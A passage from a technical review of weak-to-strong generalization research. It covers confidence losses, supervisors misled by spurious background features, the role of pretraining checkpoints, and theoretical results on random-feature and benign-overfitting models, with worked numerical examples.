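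Dropout, weight decay and low-rank updates brought no significant improvement. Neither did training a linear probe before fine-tuning the other layers, or averaging the weights during training. Keeping only the examples on which the supervisor was most confident helped when the weak labels were right about 60% of the time, but stopped helping once their accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

The confidence loss was the main success. It is a close relative of *bootstrapping*, an older remedy for noisy labels that mixes each label with the network's own prediction. For each example, the student trains towards

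target = (1 − α) · w + α · h

where w is the supervisor's probability that the answer is 1, and h is the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The cut-off for rounding moves so that half of each batch counts as 1. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training and then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and at 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct and the student leans towards "correct". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. Once α has reached its full value, the target is always on the student's side of 0.5 when the two disagree. The supervisor's labels can still change the student's answers indirectly, through other examples, but much of what the student has learned by then stays in place. The method should therefore help when the student learns the truth before it learns the supervisor's mistakes,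 and do harm when the student's early answers are worse than the supervisor's.

The results on language tasks fit this account. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it. The loss also made students agree less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which by the formula above means the student rejected more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

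When the prompt revealed the weak label, PGR with the confidence loss averaged 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original prompts, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. The student presumably learns almost at once to repeat the supervisor's answer, and the loss then reinforces the repetition.

The moving cut-off also helps the method somewhat, because it assumes that half of the answers should be 1, which is true of these balanced datasets. Burns and colleagues say that the cut-off made little difference in most settings but a significant difference in a few.

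Bootstrapping did far less in Gu and colleagues' experiments, where it changed accuracy by less than two points in every test with raters' errors and sometimes lowered it. The two methods differ in detail, but the gap between student and supervisor probably matters more, because a student's own predictions are worth reinforcing only if they are better than its labels. The largest language models had much better features than their supervisors, whereas Gu and colleagues' classifiers were the same kind of network as some of their raters.

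### Supervisors that rely on the background

Generalised cross-entropy did help in a later study of weak supervision, where the likely mistakes have a known source. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers data with a majority group, such as cows in pastures, and a minority group, such as cows in deserts. A supervisor trained on few minority examples may learn to rely on the background. The paper examines how the student's gain depends on the minority share in the supervisor's labelled data (a) and in the data that the supervisor labels for the student (u).

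In their theory, both models are linear regressions on pretrained features. The supervisor's features mix subject and background in more dimensions than the student's do. The formulas are simplest when the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the student has plenty of data, and the test data are half minority. Up to a common factor, the expected errors are then

supervisor: p + (½ − a)² · m

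student: 1 + (u − a)² · m

where p is at least 2 and grows with the number of background dimensions in the supervisor's features, and m measures how far apart the two groups are in those features.

If the minority shares are equal, the second term of the student's error is zero, and the student always has a lower error than its supervisor. For example, if a is 0.4, p is 2 and m is 20, the supervisor's error is 2.2, and a student whose data also have a 40% minority has an error of 1. If the student's data have a 10% minority, its error is 2.8, which is worse than its supervisor's however many examples it trains on.

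The supervisor's estimates are most accurate for the mix of backgrounds it trained on, just as a regression line is most accurate near the average of the data it was fit to. The student doesn't share the supervisor's background features, so it learns the supervisor's answers averaged over the mix of backgrounds in its own training data. If that mix differs from the supervisor's, the estimates it learns are less accurate.

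All the error in this theory comes from random noise in the supervisor's own training labels. Without that noise, neither model would make mistakes, regardless of the minority shares. The theory assumes both models can represent the task perfectly, so it doesn't cover a supervisor that can tell cows from camels only by the background.

Liu and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on frozen features from five pretrained image networks, with up to ten pairings of supervisor and student on each of four datasets. When the supervisor's data were balanced, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had seen few or no minority examples, students gained most when their own data were similarly unbalanced, and gained less as the share of minority examples in their data rose towards half.

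Imitable errors could explain why balanced data would make things worse. Suppose a supervisor is right on 98% of majority pictures and 60% of minority ones. If 5% of the student's pictures are from the minority, about 4% of its labels are wrong. If half are, 21% are wrong, and nearly all of those errors are on minority pictures, where the background is misleading. The balanced data therefore make it much easier for the student to learn how its supervisor uses the background.

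Their remedy starts after the usual weak-to-strong training. They select the examples on which the student is most confident, then retrain the student on the weak labels for those examples with generalised cross-entropy. The method doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of imbalance, with mean relative gains between 4.3% and 11.7% on the four datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 21% in relative terms.

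When the supervisor's data were unbalanced, selecting examples improved accuracy more than changing the loss did. Average accuracy fell by 2.7 to 5.1 points without the selection and by 0.5 to 1 point with ordinary cross-entropy. Minority examples were less common among the confident ones, so the selection removed many of the pictures that a background-reliant supervisor is most likely to mislabel. When the supervisor's data were balanced and the student's were not, changing the loss mattered more, adding 1 to 3.5 points.

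Burns and colleagues tried the same loss and it failed, but that doesn't contradict these results, because they fine-tuned whole language models and did not first select examples by the student's confidence. When they did select examples, they used the supervisor's confidence. A supervisor that relies on the background will often confidently mislabel a cow in a desert.

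## Whether pretraining itself produces weak-to-strong gains

A pretrained student may beat its supervisor because of its pretraining, its size or its architecture. In an experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet supervised probes on two pretrained DINO networks. The probe on a ResNet-50 beat AlexNet's 56.6% accuracy by 4.1 points (PGR 57.8%), and the probe on a larger vision transformer (ViT) beat it by 7.6 points (PGR 41.5%).

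### Better features, a smaller share of the gap

The ViT has better features than the ResNet, as its probe is 11.2 points more accurate when both probes are trained on correct labels (74.9% against 63.7%). When both are trained on AlexNet's labels, the ViT probe is only 3.5 points more accurate, which is about 31% of that improvement. Because this share is smaller than the ResNet probe's PGR of 57.8%, switching to the ViT lowered PGR even though it raised accuracy. The ViT probe would have had to reach 67.2% accuracy to keep PGR at 57.8%.

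One plausible reason is that the better features help most on pictures that AlexNet finds hard, where its labels are least reliable. They could also make AlexNet's mistakes easier to predict, as in the earlier example of prompt length. The accuracies alone can't distinguish these explanations, but they set a minimum for how many mistakes the probes corrected. AlexNet mislabels 43.4% of pictures, and a student can gain accuracy only by correcting some of those labels. The ResNet probe must have corrected at least 9% of the mistakes (4.1/43.4) and the ViT probe at least 18%.

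The network with better features thus had the larger gain in absolute terms. But the two networks also differ in architecture, and the comparison doesn't include a student without pretraining.

### Students from different stages of pretraining

A cleaner test keeps the student's architecture and size fixed and varies only how long it has been pretrained. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during pretraining) of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Smaller models, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, served as supervisors.

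The students learned to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. One dataset, CAI-Harmless, covers harmlessness, and the other, drawn from HH-RLHF, covers helpfulness. Yao and colleagues split each dataset into three parts of 4,000 examples each, one with correct labels, one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing. They trained each student for one epoch and repeated the runs with five random seeds.

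Students from the earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisor. With more pretraining, their accuracy rose past the supervisor's, then levelled off and fluctuated. Both model families showed this pattern on both tasks. Yao and colleagues cite Pythia's first 15 checkpoints as an example of the early failure. Pythia's developers saved many checkpoints near the start, so these 15 cover less than 3% of pretraining (4,000 of 143,000 steps).

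Yao and colleagues then compared how well two measures predict a student's accuracy across the first 50 checkpoints. One is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the checkpoint's last layer with correct labels. The other is the evaluation loss, which measures how well the checkpoint does on the standard pretraining objective. In this table, R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. The rank correlations for loss are negative because a lower loss is better.

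| Model and task | Probe, R² | Loss, R² | Probe, rank correlation | Loss, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |

They conclude that probe accuracy predicts the gains substantially better than loss does. This holds on both measures for Pythia. It is less clear for OLMo, where loss has the stronger rank correlation on harmlessness and an equal R² on helpfulness.

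### Salience or general capability

These results show that students need some pretraining to beat their supervisors on these tasks. But pretraining also makes a model more capable in general, so salience may not be the reason.

A student is unlikely to beat its supervisor if the same model couldn't do so with correct labels. Suppose the supervisor is right 65% of the time. Trained on correct labels, an early checkpoint would reach 60% accuracy and a later one 72%. The later student could then beat the supervisor when the earlier one doesn't, even if both are equally prone to copying its mistakes. Gains may first appear only because the model has become good enough at the task to exceed 65%.

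The correlation with probe accuracy has the same problem. In their main text, Yao and colleagues describe the student as a linear head on a frozen network. If so, the probe and the student are both linear classifiers on the same model, one trained on correct labels and the other on weak labels. Probe accuracy then almost measures the strong ceiling, and it should rise and fall with student accuracy whether or not the student copies its supervisor's mistakes.

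Plotting the performance gap recovered (PGR) over pretraining would help show whether pretraining itself produces the gains. If PGR kept rising after the ceiling had passed the supervisor, better ceilings alone would not explain the gains. Yao and colleagues trained ceilings on correct labels, but they analyzed the students' accuracy rather than PGR. Probing for the supervisor's mistakes would test salience more directly, but neither their experiments nor those by Burns and colleagues included such probes.

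### A theory in which correct labels fail too

Yao and colleagues also propose a theory of why pretraining is necessary. In their model, each input x is a list of d random numbers. The inputs vary most along one direction, v, where their variance is 1 + λ, and have variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to v.

The correct answer is f(v\*·x), where v\* is the target direction and f is a fixed curved function. The *alignment coefficient* ρ = |v·v\*| measures how well the dominant direction of the inputs, v, matches v\*. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

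The student predicts f(w·x), where training can adjust the direction w. Pretraining sets the initial w to the direction of greatest variance in unlabelled inputs, found by principal component analysis (PCA). With enough inputs, the student's initial alignment with the target is therefore about ρ. The supervisor predicts f(v_weak·x), where v_weak is a fixed direction whose alignment with v\* is γ.

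The theory covers targets that are hard to learn. Yao and colleagues assume that f has no overall linear or quadratic trend, so its slope averages zero over the inputs. One such function is z³ − 3z when z has variance 1. If w is nearly at right angles to the target, the labels then provide almost no information about which way to turn w. As in Awano and Suzuki's model, a random start in about 1,000 dimensions has an alignment of only 0.03 with the target.

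Yao and colleagues adapt a theorem by Jones-McCormick and colleagues (2025) to show that a randomly initialized student makes essentially no progress when it sees a number of examples proportional to d, even if every label is correct. The strong ceiling is then worse than the supervisor, so there is no gap for the student to recover. In this model, the student needs pretraining primarily to learn the task at all, and only secondarily to resist wrong labels.

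In the theory, the supervisor starts with a fixed alignment γ. The theory doesn't explain how this weaker model learned a task that the stronger one can't learn from correct labels. Presumably the supervisor had some pretraining too.

### Where the pull towards the truth exceeds the bias

Theorem 3.3 concerns students that already start near the truth. It states that there is a threshold τ below 1 such that, whenever w·v\* is at least τ,

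⟨∇L(w), w − v\*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v\*‖² − φ‖w − v\*‖

Here L is the student's average loss on the weak labels and ∇L is its gradient. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so if the left side is positive, a small enough step brings the student closer to the truth. On the right side, μ measures how sharply the loss on correct labels curves upward around v\*, and the supervisor's bias φ is the largest change its errors can make to the gradient.

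The first term is the pull towards the truth, and the second is the largest push away from it that the bias could cause. The pull is larger whenever the student's distance from v\* exceeds φ/μ. For example, if μ is 1 and φ is 0.2, then at distance 0.5 the pull is 0.25 and the push is at most 0.10. At distance 0.2 both terms are 0.04, and the theorem no longer guarantees progress.

Theorem 3.5 shows that a student that starts inside this region stays there during training with high probability if the supervisor's bias is small and the learning rate is low. The bound on the student's expected squared distance falls from 2 − 2τ towards 2φ²/μ² plus a term that depends on the learning rate.

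But this doesn't prove that the student will beat its supervisor. The student can copy the supervisor exactly by setting w = v_weak, which makes both the loss on weak labels and its gradient zero. If v_weak lies inside the region, Theorem 3.3 therefore implies that the supervisor's distance from the truth is at most φ/μ. The student's floor of 2φ²/μ² is at least twice the square of that distance, so the bound allows the student to end up worse than its supervisor.

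The guarantee holds only if the supervisor lies outside the region. Yao and colleagues argue that a weak supervisor may well lie outside it. But they also require φ to be small, and a supervisor far from the truth will usually have a large bias.

### What the simulations add

In simulations with 200 dimensions and a supervisor alignment of 0.5, students that started with an alignment of 0.7 or 0.9 ended up closer to the truth than their supervisor, but a student that started at 0.1 did not. This is a weak test because a student with an alignment of 0.7 was already closer to the truth than the supervisor before it saw any weak labels (a distance of 0.77 versus 1).

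A different run, with an alignment coefficient of 0.4, gives better evidence. The student started further from the truth than its supervisor but still ended closer to it at suitable learning rates, so the gain over the supervisor came from training on the weak labels. In the first set of runs, the error slowly returned towards the supervisor's level when training went on too long, as expected when copying the supervisor minimises the loss.

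These simulations are easier than the problem in the theorem because the students could learn from a linear trend that is absent from the theorem's setting. The function z³ − 3z has no linear trend only when z has variance 1. Yao and colleagues set λ to 15, which with ρ = 0.4 makes the variance along the target 1 + 15 × 0.16 = 3.4 and the function's average slope 7.2.

The size of the favourable region is also uncertain. For three example functions, Yao and colleagues prove that it extends at least 0.6° to 6.1° from the truth, depending on the function, and they report about 50° in simulations. But they had fixed the alignment coefficient in those simulations at 0.65, which corresponds to 49.5°, so the reported angle is roughly where they placed the student. They did not look for the edge of the region. With λ = 15, the pull towards the truth at that point was 0.245, less than the supervisor's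 bias of 0.288. The student might still improve, because the bias need not point directly away from the truth, but improvement isn't guaranteed.

### Gains without pretraining

Yao and colleagues call pretraining an essential prerequisite for weak-to-strong gains, but in their appendix they limit this claim to large language models. They accept that gains can occur without pretraining in several theoretical models, including the two-layer network of Oh and colleagues, which learned hard signals from inputs that also had easy ones.

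Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, give an even simpler case. The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks with a random first layer. Training adjusts only the second layer, so neither network learns any features. The supervisor has few units and learns from correct labels. The student has many more units and learns only from the supervisor's outputs, yet it can reach a much lower error than the supervisor.

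Here, a large student and early stopping take the place of pretraining. In a network with many random units, the most prominent directions are smooth, simple functions of the input, while the faint ones fluctuate rapidly. A supervisor with few units can only roughly approximate a smooth target, and much of its error fluctuates rapidly. The student fits the smooth part of the supervisor's output first, so if training stops early enough, the student does not learn most of the supervisor's error.

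Suppose the correct answers have an average square of 1 and lie along a direction of the student's features with s² = 1. The supervisor's output is 0.9 times the correct answer plus fluctuating errors with an average square of 0.09, which lie along directions with s² = 0.01. Its squared error is 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.10. By the earlier formula for the fitted share, with a learning rate of 0.1, the student goes through these stages:

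| Steps | Share of the smooth part fitted | Share of the errors fitted | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.011 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 95% | 0.091 |

After 100 steps, the student has recovered about 89% of the gap to a perfect ceiling. After 3,000, it has recovered only 9%.

In this model, the correct concept is salient because it suits the network's architecture. If the target fluctuated rapidly, the student would learn it no faster than the errors. Yao and colleagues' theory assumes a target that an untrained network can't easily learn, so the two results are compatible. Whether pretraining is necessary depends on how hard the task is without it. With only 4,000 examples, an untrained language model would have little chance of learning which chatbot replies are harmless.

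### How far such a student can improve

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gains. Again let the correct answers have an average square of 1, and let L be the supervisor's squared error. Suppose the supervisor is the best least-squares fit its features allow. Its error is orthogonal to its output, so the output's average square is 1 − L.

A student that starts from zero and trains by gradient descent on unlimited weak labels keeps between 0% and 100% of the supervisor's output along each direction. It can shrink parts of the output but can't enlarge any. All the outputs it can reach lie in a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the supervisor's output. The distance from the correct answers to that ball gives

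student's squared error ≥ ¼ · [√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)]²

For small L, the right side is about L².

| Supervisor's squared error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.10 | 0.009 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |

The PGR column uses a ceiling with no error. In the example above, the student's error of 0.011 is already close to the lowest possible value.

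The limit doesn't depend on where the features came from, so it also applies to a linear head on pretrained features if the head starts from zero. Pretraining can bring such a student closer to the limit by making the correct concept more prominent than the errors, but it can't take the student past it. The limit doesn't apply to students that start with some knowledge of the answer, like the ones in Yao and colleagues' theory.

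### Weak labels that look almost random

A student model can sometimes learn to classify almost perfectly from a supervisor's labels that are barely better than chance. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves this for a two-class task with Gaussian features, which the paper treats as an idealised version of what pretraining produces. The supervisor trains on n correct labels and then labels a much larger set of examples for the student. Both models are linear classifiers that fit all their training labels exactly, using the smallest weights that do so.

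The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so the student could copy the supervisor perfectly. The answer depends on one of a few prominent directions in both sets of features, but these directions stand out more in the student's.

The theorem describes what happens as n grows, with the other quantities growing as powers of n. Its conditions allow the following case, for example:

| | Supervisor | Student |
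|---|---|---|
| Number of features | n^1.5 | n² |
| Number of prominent features | n^0.4 | n^0.5 |
| Variance of a prominent feature relative to the others | n^0.2 | n^0.4 |

As n grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%. The strong model's accuracy would also approach 50% if it trained on the same n correct labels. But if it trains on between n^1.5 and n^1.6 examples labeled by the supervisor, its accuracy approaches 100%. With n = 1,000, that would be roughly 32,000 to 63,000 weak labels, compared with about 4,000 correct labels for the same result. These numbers only illustrate the scale, because the theorem does not give the models' accuracy at any particular n. In Wu and Sahai's simulations with n = 50, the strong model's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels and did not jump to 100%.

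The student succeeds because the supervisor's answers contain a faint trace of the truth. For a new example, let x₁ be the feature whose sign is the correct answer, scaled to have variance 1. A classifier's score is then proportional to k·x₁ + g, where g is independent noise with variance 1. Its accuracy is

½ + arctan(k)/π

With k = 0.1 the accuracy is 53%, and with k = 10 it is 97%. The supervisor has a small k because its weights are spread over a huge number of irrelevant features. In the student's features, x₁ is prominent and most of the irrelevant features are faint. As the number of weak labels grows, the student learns the labels' dependence on x₁ faster than it learns their errors, so its k increases.

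This is consistent with the limit on squared error because accuracy depends only on the sign of the score. If the supervisor's labels are nearly random, L is close to 1, and so is the student's lowest possible squared error. The student can still be 100% accurate if its scores are tiny but always have the right sign.

Wu and Sahai's student can't find the prominent features without labels. In the cases their theorem covers, random variation in the many faint features hides the prominent ones, so PCA fails to recover them even from all the available inputs. The features make the correct concept easy to learn, but the student has to use the weak labels to find it. By contrast, Yao and colleagues' pretrained student starts from the direction that PCA finds, so it is close to the target before it sees any labels.

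Adding weak labels doesn't help indefinitely. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its supervisor once it has far more weak labels than features. They expect this to happen with fewer labels if the supervisor relies heavily on a direction that is moderately prominent in the student's features.
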